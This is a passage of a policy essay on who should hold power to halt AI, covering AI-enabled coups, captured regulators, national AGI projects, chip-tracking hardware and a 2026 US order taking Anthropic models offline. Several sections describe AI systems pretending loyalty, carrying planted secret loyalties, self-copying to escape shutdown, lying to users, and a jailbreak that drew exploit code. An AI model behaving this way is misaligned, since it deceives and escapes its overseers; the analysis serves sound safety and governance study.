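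Giving a president and an opposition party access to the same AI model would not make them equally powerful, because the president also has the police, the tax records and the power to dismiss officials. Critics of central control can reply that it would widen this gap, because the president would keep the model while the opposition lost it. This is their best answer, and it applies to any control that exempts the government, but it has less force against a halt that binds the government too.

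Other people who gain access may want to kill rather than rule. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that terrorists will probably find some use for AI, and would respond by restricting dangerous materials and equipment, as governments already do. They think wide access favours defenders against cyberattacks, who can find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers exploit them. Google, for example, has used language models to find security problems in open-source software. But this advantage depends on having flaws that can be repaired, and a legislature has no comparable way to protect itself against a leader who uses AI to identify and intimidate its members.

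Some people who take the case for restraint seriously accept much of what its critics say. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* warns that international restraint tends to concentrate power and could unwisely give ground to authoritarian regimes. According to the essay, the concentration is likely to be worse when a scheme lets safety research continue and approves some new systems, although a good scheme probably should do both. Officials enforcing a complete ban only have to catch violators, but officials running this kind of scheme also choose who may keep building.

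### Who is in charge without public control

If governments were denied these powers, the few companies that can afford to train frontier AI would make most of the decisions about it. That should also trouble critics who fear central control. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), Lazar, Howard and Narayanan argue that the greatest risks have historically come from the people who control a technology, and in this case those people would be company executives.

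Narayanan and Kapoor agree that corporate concentration is a danger and say licensing would increase it by keeping competitors out. They would require developers of high-stakes systems to be open about them, promote competition and consider taxing AI companies to support the arts and journalism. They also note that any well-funded organisation or state can afford to train a leading model. Few organisations or states have that much money, however, and most people could use an open model only if one of those few chose to publish it. A company that had published one model could still keep its next, more powerful model private.

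Thierer's proposal has a related weakness. Coordination among developers and professional bodies works only while the developers cooperate, and a company that expected to win the race would have the least reason to cooperate.

The critics could also say that a company is easier to restrain than a state. A company has no army or prisons, its customers can leave, and a government can sue it or break it up. But this argument requires a government strong enough to overrule the company, so it can't justify refusing all public control. It is most persuasive against a single authority over the world's compute. An order to one company to switch off one model gives a would-be tyrant much less power, provided that a court can overturn it and officials can't quickly issue many more.

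## Scenarios in which the overseer causes the catastrophe

Supporters and critics of central control both worry about what an overseer might do with the power to stop AI, but other researchers worry more about what the same people could do with AI itself. A president or company executive could use advanced AI to take over a country. The system would be working as he wished, and he might also be the person with the authority to switch it off.

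Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, develops this view at length. It is about AI far more capable than any available when they wrote, which surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, political strategy, hacking and similar tasks. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects, and that even established democracies are at risk.

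### Why coups have needed other people

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. A few battalions could be enough if they kept the rest of the army from intervening, but the soldiers in those battalions had to obey. Forethought attributes the rarity of coups in mature democracies to soldiers' loyalty to democratic institutions and their expectation that other soldiers will be loyal too. A ruler also can't govern for long if civil servants and other workers refuse to work for him.

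An AI workforce that is openly loyal to one leader would remove this limit. Suppose an army hurriedly replaces soldiers with robots during a crisis with a rival power. The president insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief, and the designers train them to follow both the law and the president without settling which comes first. A plotter who orders human soldiers to surround parliament has to worry that some will refuse, but a thousand robots running the same model would probably all make the same decision.

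Forethought proposes training military and government AI to refuse illegal orders, and dividing command of autonomous weapons so that no one person controls enough of them to stage a coup. It also proposes fitting the weapons with a remote off-switch that people operate and that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement. An off-switch can therefore protect against a coup, as long as the plotter doesn't control it.

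An AI system that obeys the law needs a way to settle what the law is. Designers could train it to defer to a committee, much as people defer to courts, but Forethought warns that the committee could then stage a coup. If a supreme court baselessly claimed the powers of the president and the legislature today, the army would probably ignore it, but robots trained to defer completely would obey. Forethought's main advice is to test models on very many ambiguous cases beforehand, though it accepts that testers won't think of all of them.

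AI systems could also be secretly loyal to someone. An executive who had replaced most of his researchers with obedient AI systems could tell those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation could do the same to its successors. If an army later bought the resulting systems, its officers couldn't refuse to join the plot because they wouldn't know about it.

The proposed safeguards include splitting development among separate teams, buying military AI from several independent suppliers, and giving outside auditors access to a model's internal workings and training data. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that audits without such access mostly missed a hidden loyalty in its test models, while checks of the training data caught it. The law may not deter insiders much. According to *AI Integrity* (2026), US courts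 do not seem to have decided whether the main computer-crime statute covers employees who subvert a model through access they are entitled to.

Finally, a few people could have the most powerful systems to themselves. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and a lead of a few months could become enormous once AI speeds up AI research. The head of a company could demand unrestricted access for the sake of productivity, and a head of state could demand it for national security. Either could then use the systems to plan a coup, hack into military systems or design weapons without recruiting human experts who might report the plan.

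Forethought therefore wants developers to disclose what their internal systems can do and who is using them. It recommends sharing strategic abilities widely, keeping weapons-design abilities from the public, and having several government bodies oversee any military work. It strongly advises against giving a dangerous capability to only one holder. A licensing law would do this if it reserved the capability for a single agency.

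Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. But it argues that many potential plotters are opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance, and that leaders who don't know who will be in a position to seize power have a reason to support strong protections. The second argument is weaker for a sitting president, who may have a good idea that he will be in that position.

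### A captured regulator

Concentrated power is not in itself a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who predicts a catastrophe must also explain why the available means of correction would fail. In a country whose AI authority registers chips, licenses large training runs and can order any model shut down, whether correction works depends partly on who gains control of that authority.

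Suppose the country's leading developer captures the authority. Most of its technical staff used to work for the company, and several hope to return. They write the licence tests around the company's own safety methods, so a rival that uses different methods waits eight months for approval. They can see from the register where the rival is adding chips, and one of them tells a former colleague. The authority orders the rival's model shut down within an hour of it behaving oddly, but decides only to monitor the leading company's model when it develops a similar fault.

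The rival's customers would have few other suppliers. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 per cent of the language-model use that businesses built into their own software, according to figures in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026). Halting even one of these companies could greatly strengthen the others. The catastrophe would come later, when either the favoured company's executives used their lead to seize power or the authority failed to stop a dangerous model that the company had built.

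Review could still correct the wrongful shutdown. The rival has the motive and the expertise to challenge it, and if the authority has to publish its reasons, a court can compare its treatment of the two faults. The failure to stop the favoured company's model is harder to appeal because the authority gave no order, so it needs an earlier check, when the authority gathers information. Whistleblowers and auditors whom the company didn't choose could report to the legislature as well as to the authority. These checks would weaken as rivals closed, because fewer people outside the company would understand its systems.

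### An elected government that turns authoritarian

Now suppose the authority works properly for six years, until a new president wins a fair election and puts a loyalist in charge of it. The president doesn't need to change the law. His staff can use the register to see which universities, newspapers and opposition-run cities have a lot of computing power. The authority tells a company whose model gives accurate answers about the president's finances that its next licence needs "further testing". When the opposition uses AI agents to organise volunteers, the authority cites suspected misuse and orders the company to suspend the party's accounts.

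As critics of central control fear, the controls widen the president's advantage over his opponents. Cheap AI labour could make the controls much more useful to him. Forethought points out that governments often leave legal powers unused because they lack the staff, and that AI would let a leader enforce laws selectively against his enemies. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of large-scale surveillance. An AI system could easily search a register too long for the authority's clerks to study.

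Voters could remove the overseer at the next election, but by then he may have silenced the people who would have campaigned against him. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes voting as the way people hold a government to their goals, and notes that those in power can also control the people, for example by restricting free speech.

An earlier check is possible when the company carries out the order. An engineer who is told to suspend a political party's accounts can ask to see a judge's signature, and can tell a journalist if there isn't one. Coups have needed the cooperation of people like her, and a shutdown law can preserve or remove that need. If the law makes companies connect their systems to a switch that an official can operate directly, no one at the company can refuse the order. However, the engineer could also delay a justified order while a dangerous system spread. A law could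 reduce that risk by requiring a judge's approval only for orders against particular users, and letting officials halt a whole model without it.

### A state project that halts its rivals

In the last case, everyone in the government means well. Ministers decide that competition between AI companies is too dangerous and start a national project. The authority refuses licences for all other large training runs, uses the register to find chips for the project, and orders the companies to shut down their most capable models. The director hears that a foreign project is close behind and shortens the safety tests. The project's system, which by now does most of the research, has a goal that nobody intended. It behaves well until it has copied itself onto computers elsewhere.

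The director can switch off the original, but not the copies. The shutdown orders may have prevented an accident at one of the companies, but they also closed the only other organisations with the skill to notice the fault or systems strong enough to help contain the copies.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) explains why a national project in a race would be especially prone to this. Its supporters expect the first state with superintelligence to gain a decisive military advantage. For that to happen, the system's abilities would have to improve too fast for rivals to catch up. Such fast improvement leaves little time to develop new methods of control, and the race draws researchers away from that work.

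Court review would come too late here. The useful check is before training, when inspectors who don't answer to the director can examine the tests and an official outside the project can refuse to let it continue. The AI Kill Switch Act wouldn't provide such an official because it covers only large commercial operators. The government would have to give someone the authority to stop its own project while believing that any delay could make it lose the race.

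### One project or several

In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to fund a national programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most mental work. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson ask whether it would be wise to centralise Western AGI development, either by merging it all into one project or by closing all but the leading one. Several companies under a common licensing authority would not count as centralised by their definition.

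The race between Western companies tempts each to neglect safety, and a single project would end it. That project could also get government help to protect its model weights from theft. A reader who commented on *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* added an argument based on Bostrom's urn, in which each project that builds AGI draws a ball. The reader thinks a bad draw does more harm than a good one can repair, because it is easier to destroy humanity than to protect it. In the reader's example, each draw carries a 5 per cent risk of misalignment, so five projects would have about a 23 per cent chance of at least one disaster if the risks were independent. The reader applied similar reasoning to theft. A thief with a 33 per cent chance of success against each of three projects has a 70 per cent chance of robbing at least one.

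In the same discussion, Hadshar and Davidson's side replied that more projects also mean more attempts to solve alignment. One responsible company could find a solution and share it, or prove to the others that their methods were dangerous. They also thought a misaligned system was more worrying if it had no equals than if it was surrounded by powerful aligned ones. Both arguments depend on the projects being different. If every company trains its models in much the same way, all five of five projects may fail together, and the extra four add less risk but also less chance of solving alignment.

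Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralising AI development in one project is probably bad on balance, but are very uncertain. They expect China to respond by speeding up and trying harder to steal the model weights, which would offset much of the gain in safety. Their main concern is that the project would concentrate power. With no competitors, fewer outsiders could detect a hidden loyalty, and the project would have less reason to sell its best systems to anyone. Its founders could write checks and balances into its charter, but a powerful project might ignore them, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling good products to survive.

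They acknowledge that they put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10 per cent, lower than many people's estimates. Someone who puts it at 50 per cent could accept their fears about power and still prefer one project, but would also have to believe that centralising reduces misalignment risk. It wouldn't if China raced harder in response.

Much also depends on who would run the project. One commenter had been considering its benefits but dropped the idea after concluding that President Trump would appoint somebody who didn't care about the dangers. Later in the discussion, after several companies had released models that lied to users, one defender of multiple projects had become more worried about racing. They still thought two projects were probably better than one, but probably also better than six.

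Hadshar and Davidson think how projects are designed matters more than how many there are. A single project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then let private companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. Alternatively, several projects could each need a central body's approval before training a much more capable system. That would avoid a monopoly on development but require a licensing authority, which a leading company could capture.

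### The race with China

The main argument for a national project is that China will build superintelligence if the United States doesn't. Katzke and Futerman accept its assumptions but argue that they count against racing. If superintelligence would let its owner defeat any army, a rival has reason to attack the project before it finishes. Losing control of such a system would be disastrous for the state that built it. Even a system that stayed under control would give a few officials or executives the means to overpower everyone else in their own country, so democracy would depend on their goodwill and competence.

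They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each does better by racing no matter what the other does. Their illustrative payoffs give each country 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better if *p* is above one in nine, so inspections could be far from perfect and still make restraint sensible.

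This result depends heavily on the 0. Katzke and Futerman themselves assume that a state regards being at a rival's mercy as a worst case, which suggests a much lower figure. If it were −50, a government would need to be about 86 per cent confident in its rival before holding back. Their claim that very large data centres are hard to hide is stronger, although they acknowledge that better algorithms or training spread over many sites could change that.

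Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war. In an interview for Forethought, Hadshar discussed another possibility, a shared project. The coalition would be modelled on Intelsat, originally an intergovernmental satellite organisation, and would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure rather than a weapon. It would let more governments object to misuse, but its members could also fight for control of it.

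### Whether the AI would obey

Many people who worry about misalignment would say that a plotter couldn't rely on his AI. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a dictator would lose control of a superintelligence just as anyone else would.

Forethought answers that coups are possible whether or not alignment succeeds. A plotter might use a misaligned system that only pretended to be loyal, and his coup could succeed until the system took power from him. A plotter would be less tempted to use an obviously misaligned system, so the danger is greatest when a system seems obedient, whether or not it is.

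The objection also matters mainly for a coup that uses superhuman AI, because only that scenario requires the obedience that misalignment researchers doubt. Even then, the AI may need to obey for only a few days. An authoritarian president can misuse a register and a licence with ordinary software, and a captured regulator can favour one company without any AI. The state project fails because its system disobeys.

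The objection applies more strongly to some of the remedies. Sharing powerful models with legislators, auditors and rival companies makes a coup harder, but if the models are misaligned, it also gives them more places to escape from. People who expect AI to disobey therefore have good reason to restrict access or stop development, even though spreading access would make sense if they expected it to obey. Audits for hidden goals are useful either way, because an auditor looking for a loyalty that an executive planted may also find a goal that nobody intended.

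## The view that controls can be built to need less trust

Some researchers share the critics' fear of abuse but would still build the controls. They would design them so that an overseer learns less and cannot act alone. They hope that cryptography and tamper-resistant hardware can partly replace the trust that other plans place in officials' honesty.

### Early warnings and safeguards

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue at length for governing compute and then describe how it could go wrong. Monitoring computation can expose people's private affairs, companies' trade secrets could leak from the regulator, and outsiders could hijack a switch that turns chips off remotely.

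They propose five safeguards. The controls should leave out small-scale and consumer computing. Regulators should use technology that protects privacy, so that they might receive only a yes or no on whether a computation complied. They should restrict compute in advance only where the possible harm is too large for anyone to pay for afterwards. They should review their thresholds at least once a year. The law should limit what regulators can demand and provide for court review, whistleblower protection and independent inspectors inside the agency.

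Regulators can leave consumers out of compute controls fairly easily. Sastry and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 of the chips made in 2022 were high-end AI chips for data centres, and that renting enough compute for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in US rules at the time, would have cost about $100 million. A rule aimed at such runs wouldn't affect a home workstation, although they acknowledge that the distinction could blur if developers learned to train large models on many linked gaming chips.

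Most of these safeguards are promises about how officials will behave, and a later government could break or repeal them. But engineers can build in the privacy technology and, to some extent, the consumer exemption. If manufacturers put a control only into data-centre chips, no official can extend it to laptops people already own.

Later work has concentrated on the engineering. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) report on a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers. They want mechanisms that could withstand attack by a state and protect chip owners' secrets. But they also assume that government bodies are more likely than companies to pursue safety, because governments are free of commercial incentives. This openly states an assumption usually left unstated, that the overseer is trustworthy,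 and it overlooks governments' other incentives.

### Locating a chip by timing its replies

Location verification is the closest of these ideas to everyday use. A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known place, sends a chip an unpredictable message. The chip signs a reply with a secret key that the manufacturer put inside it. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

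Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to go from a server to a chip and back, it has travelled at most about 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is within about 1,500 kilometres of the server. The chip is probably closer, because light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre and network equipment adds delays. If the server were in Singapore, a 10-millisecond round trip would rule out mainland China but not Malaysia or southern Vietnam.

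Several landmarks narrow the area, because the chip must lie where all their circles overlap. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes the result as an alibi. An owner's claim that the chip is outside the overlap is false, but the method can't confirm a claimed address inside it, because many other addresses there are also possible.

The method doesn't reveal who is using the chip or what it is computing. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, expect the method to identify little more than the country the chip is in, and suggest that the chip could delay its replies to make its location even less precise. The chip could also measure its own distance from the landmark servers and report only that it was in a permitted area. However, a server very close to a chip can locate it precisely, so whoever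 chooses where the servers go determines how much the overseer learns.

There is little public evidence on how accurate chip location verification is, although the proposed Chip Security Act could make it compulsory. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that researchers have built a rudimentary prototype for Nvidia's H100 chips and that Nvidia is developing its own version. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* adds that the H100 demonstration used ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks. Neither gives a margin of error or reports how the prototype performed against someone trying to cheat.

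The landmarks can be wrong too. When *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* tested its method with public measuring stations, one of the 169 that responded reported a physically impossible time because its operator had registered the wrong location. Software can discard such a reading if it conflicts with readings from enough other stations. With only a few landmarks, an operator's clerical error might cast suspicion on an honest owner.

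Someone lying about a chip's location can easily make it look farther from a landmark server by slowing its replies, but then they can't show that it is where they claim. Making it look closer is harder. They could use a fast private line if the overseer had allowed extra time for slow networks, copy the chip's secret key to a computer near the landmark server, or take over the server itself. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) proposes a defence against copied keys. Manufacturing leaves small physical differences between chips, which a trusted party could record before sale and the landmark servers could check later.

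A chip in a crate sends no replies, so the method can't detect diversion between export and installation, as Avellar and Grunewald point out. Transformer says that is when smuggling typically happens. The overseer would notice only that an expected chip had never appeared, and would have to send someone to look. Inspectors can also be fooled. US prosecutors allege that men linked to the server maker Super Micro showed inspectors dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers, after shipping the real ones to China. A sticker is much easier to copy than a secret key, so timing checks and inspections work better together than either does alone.

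Customers' trust is a bigger obstacle to chip tracking than money. Transformer explains that Nvidia has been reluctant to endorse a legal tracking requirement because overseas customers might stop trusting chips that the US government can track. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the chip software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the landmarks.

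### Proving how a chip was used

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature built into or attached to AI chips that reports on or limits their use. The most ambitious version is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, which Petrie and colleagues developed for ARIA, a British research funding agency. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure beside a small "guarantee processor" that could monitor everything entering and leaving the chip. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could also burn out fuses to disable the chip permanently.

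Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10²⁶ operations and a developer trains a model on three groups of chips. The guarantee processors count 2 × 10²⁵ operations in one group, 3 × 10²⁵ in another and 4 × 10²⁵ in the last. They exchange these counts as signed, encrypted receipts, add them to get 9 × 10²⁵, and issue a signed statement that the run used fewer than 10²⁶. An inspector can check the signature without learning the exact total, the training data or anything about the model.

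The developer might also have to prove that it did no secret training on the same chips. To do this, it has to show that the receipts for all its other work, plus records of idle time, add up to everything the data centre could have computed. The proof covers only chips the inspector knows about, so the inspector also needs some way of finding hidden ones.

Petrie and colleagues also describe tests in which the developer never sees the questions and the tester never sees the model. Hiding the questions would make it harder for a developer to train a model to pass a particular test.

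The table shows how far the parts had got according to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, and the other works above.

| Part | Stage | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in secret keys, signed firmware and operation counters | On sale in Nvidia's H100 | Protection against an owner who attacks the chip physically |
| Location checks by timing | Prototype, with an Nvidia version in development | Published accuracy, and tests against cheating |
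| Private tests of a model | Prototype on existing chips | A way to cover work spread over many chips |
| Tamper-resistant counting of operations | Design | A working prototype |
| FlexHEG processor and enclosure | Design | A finished device, and years of testing |
| Shared control over training runs | Concept | A prototype, and agreement on who holds the keys |

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which favours a global pause button, likewise calls FlexHEGs "conceptual hardware modules". Even a finished design would take years to come into wide use. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the parts to all the leading chips, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier work. Attaching a device to existing chips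 would be quicker, but an owner could detach it more easily. Anyone who expects superintelligence within three years therefore can't count on FlexHEGs.

The enclosures wouldn't have to be unbreakable. Ansari argues that a state's laboratories could probably defeat the protections on a single chip, but would find it very hard to do so on the thousands needed for a frontier model. It may be enough for tampering to leave marks that an inspector can find later.

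A proof that keeps an owner's data secret can still be used to restrict what the owner does. FlexHEG receipts could identify which data went into a model. A government worried about biological weapons could require proof that a developer had left out dangerous research on viruses, and another government could use the same receipts to check that a developer had left out a banned newspaper. Neither government would see the rest of the data.

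Petrie and colleagues reply that a device that only reports gives states no new coercive power. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that owners would always know what they were proving and could refuse an illegal demand. This is a good reason to prefer reporting to automatic enforcement. It is less reassuring where people can be jailed for refusing, because companies could no longer quietly ignore an unjust rule while pretending to obey it.

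### Dividing the keys

Somebody has to control any device that can limit what a chip does. Cryptography can divide that control among several keyholders, so that an order takes effect only when enough of them sign it. Sastry and colleagues compare this to the locks on nuclear weapons that require more than one authorised person.

Some illustrative figures show how much this could help. Suppose that a keyholder has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt and willing to sign an abusive shutdown order, and a 20 per cent chance of being unavailable when a justified order is needed. With five keyholders who are independent of one another, the chance that at least three are corrupt is

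10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or about 0.9 per cent. The same sum with 0.2 in place of 0.1 and 0.8 in place of 0.9 gives the chance that at least three are unavailable, which is about 5.8 per cent. The last column of the table adds a 5 per cent chance that a single faction captures all the keyholders together.

| Signatures needed | Abusive order succeeds | Justified order fails | Abusive order succeeds, with possible joint capture |
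|---|---|---|---|
| The only keyholder | 10% | 20% | 14.5% |
| Any one of five | 41% | 0.03% | 44% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| All five | 0.001% | 67% | 5.0% |

A three-of-five rule is less likely than a single keyholder to allow abuse or to block a justified order, which is why engineers like it. But if one faction can capture several keyholders together, abuse under that rule becomes more than six times as likely. Requiring all five signatures hardly helps, since a faction that controls everyone can supply every signature. The keyholders' independence therefore matters more than their number. Five agencies whose heads can all be fired by the president may amount to one keyholder. The failure rate is also optimistic, because it assumes that corrupt keyholders will still sign justified orders. If they refuse, a three-of-five rule fails about 14 per cent of the time.

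Honest keyholders can also make the same mistake if they all rely on the same faulty report. Sastry and colleagues note that keyholders would need to know a good deal about a training run to judge it, and that some of this information would be commercially sensitive or private.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes giving the keys to major states or blocs and requiring all of them to approve any new rule. Rivals are unlikely to be captured together, though they would probably be slow to agree. Under majority voting, several states could vote to harm another, for example by slowing down a type of chip used mainly by its companies, so powerful states would probably insist on a veto.

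The calculation changes if chips need regular permission to keep running. Petrie and colleagues explain that an owner can block a message telling a chip to stop, so a reliable remote off-switch has to be a licence that expires. Absent keyholders then make a shutdown more likely, because they can't sign the renewal. If three of five keyholders had to sign every three months, the chips would have about a 21 per cent chance of losing permission at least once in a year through absence alone.

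*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests requiring fewer keyholders' signatures to extend the existing rules than to change them. If an extension needed many signatures, a state that had found a way round the controls on its own chips could withhold its signature and disable everyone else's chips. But if one signature were enough, a state could publicly accept stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres.

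A partial answer is a permanent set of permissions, which the proposal compares to a bill of rights. These would let small clusters of chips keep working whatever the keyholders did. This would protect ordinary users but be hard to build, because nobody could reliably fix a loophole in permanent permissions.

### Rules, updates and factories

David Dalrymple, who conceived FlexHEGs, originally wanted them to need no trusted authority. The chips would enforce internationally agreed rules by themselves and report to nobody. Officials wouldn't know who owned a chip or where it was, and the rules would forbid later rules from removing this privacy. He and his co-authors concluded in their 2025 overview that this was probably not feasible, at least in early versions.

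One obstacle is that someone has to write the rules. A chip can count operations, but it can't detect whether a program is looking for software flaws to repair them or to exploit them. Rules that don't rely on intent need a technical substitute, such as a limit on training compute. Better algorithms keep making such limits out of date, so people have to decide when to change them and who gets an exception. Signatures can show that the right people approved a rule, but not that it is fair.

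Those people also need a way to put new rules into the chips by updating the firmware, the basic software that controls a device. On many current devices, only the manufacturer can sign firmware that the hardware will accept. Whoever can sign firmware could turn a chip that only responds to queries into one that reports its owner's work or stops on command. Engineers could let owners decline updates, but then owners could also decline fixes for security flaws. Petrie and colleagues add that even if a device could restrict its own future updates, the people who write its rules might not choose to limit their own power.

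Manufacturing is harder still to check, because anyone could read an open-source design, but reading it doesn't prove that the finished chip matches it. Ansari considers a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture a more serious threat from states than attacks on individual chips, because it could affect an entire production run. Petrie and colleagues propose taking sample components apart and comparing them with the published documents. If a saboteur had altered one chip in a hundred, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one altered chip. The inspectors would still have to recognise the alteration, and a bigger sample wouldn't help them do that if every chip had the same backdoor.

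Someone also has to choose the inspectors and let them in. Petrie and colleagues envisage an international body overseeing the inspections. Experts from rival states would review each design decision, and the key production lines would be closely monitored. They acknowledge that if the main states trusted one another enough, simpler checks might make FlexHEGs unnecessary. The devices would therefore be most useful to governments that will let one another's experts into their chip factories but won't let them see what their data centres are computing.

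## How have governments used and proposed shutdown powers?

Most of the hardware described above is still at the design stage. A government first forced a frontier AI model offline in June 2026, using a letter based on export law. Since spring 2026, legislators in Washington and London have proposed shutdown powers specifically for AI.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against its use for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. Within three days, US officials learned that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak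 for Fable 5, a way of prompting the model that got round its safeguards.

Officials telephoned Anthropic on Friday 12 June, and the two sides disagree about what happened next. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a person familiar with the calls who says the company dismissed the concerns. A person close to Anthropic says officials gave no details and only asked the company to take down Fable 5 within 90 minutes. The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 that evening, and the company had disabled both models for everyone by midnight.

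In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before it gave any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and said the requirement would last until further notice. He didn't explain why the requirement was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for something it could previously do without one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and doesn't publish them. This one became public only because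 Bloomberg obtained it and published it on 16 June.

The ban did not bar Americans from using either model, but it covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. The R Street Institute points out that users can sign up with little more than an email address and disguise their location with common software. Anthropic could be sure of complying only by cutting off everyone's access to both models. Its other models stayed available.

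The nationality rule probably came from the law officials used rather than from their aim. Christakis notes in *The Anthropic episode* that they had first asked for a voluntary withdrawal that would have applied to Americans too. He argues that export control was the only power they could use immediately. The president's emergency economic powers would have required him to declare a national emergency over a threat from abroad, and the Defense Production Act is mainly for directing production rather than stopping it. If he is right, officials used an export power to bring about a domestic recall that no statute clearly allowed them to order.

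The restrictions ended in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but it came back first because the government knew who would be using it. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day.

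### What the jailbreak revealed

The case for the order depends on what Fable 5 did after Amazon's researchers bypassed its safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Officials told FOX Business that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model.

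In Anthropic's much milder account, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The model found several vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same work to other models. Three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model.

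These tests matter because a jailbreak adds little danger if an attacker can get the same help from a model already on sale. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, and outsiders had only the two sides' descriptions of Amazon's report. But Christakis cites a *New York Times* report that some of the government officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading, because GPT-5.5 could do the same things.

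Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The company says the classifier stops the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. If that summary is accurate, the shutdown forced a modest improvement in a product that was already well protected.

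### Whether export law allowed it

Lutnick cited two legal powers. One lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for this concern, but says nobody had used these grounds before to require a licence for every foreigner in every country.

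The main legal dispute is over whether using a model counts as exporting it. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Fable 5 users send questions over the internet and get answers, but never receive the weights. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and those opinions were still on its website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power.

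Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares access to Fable with access to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, but exempts object code, which computers run, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to something like the source. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory might use a model's answers to train a copy, a process known as distillation. But that possibility is a weak reason to treat answers as exports if the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make object code an export.

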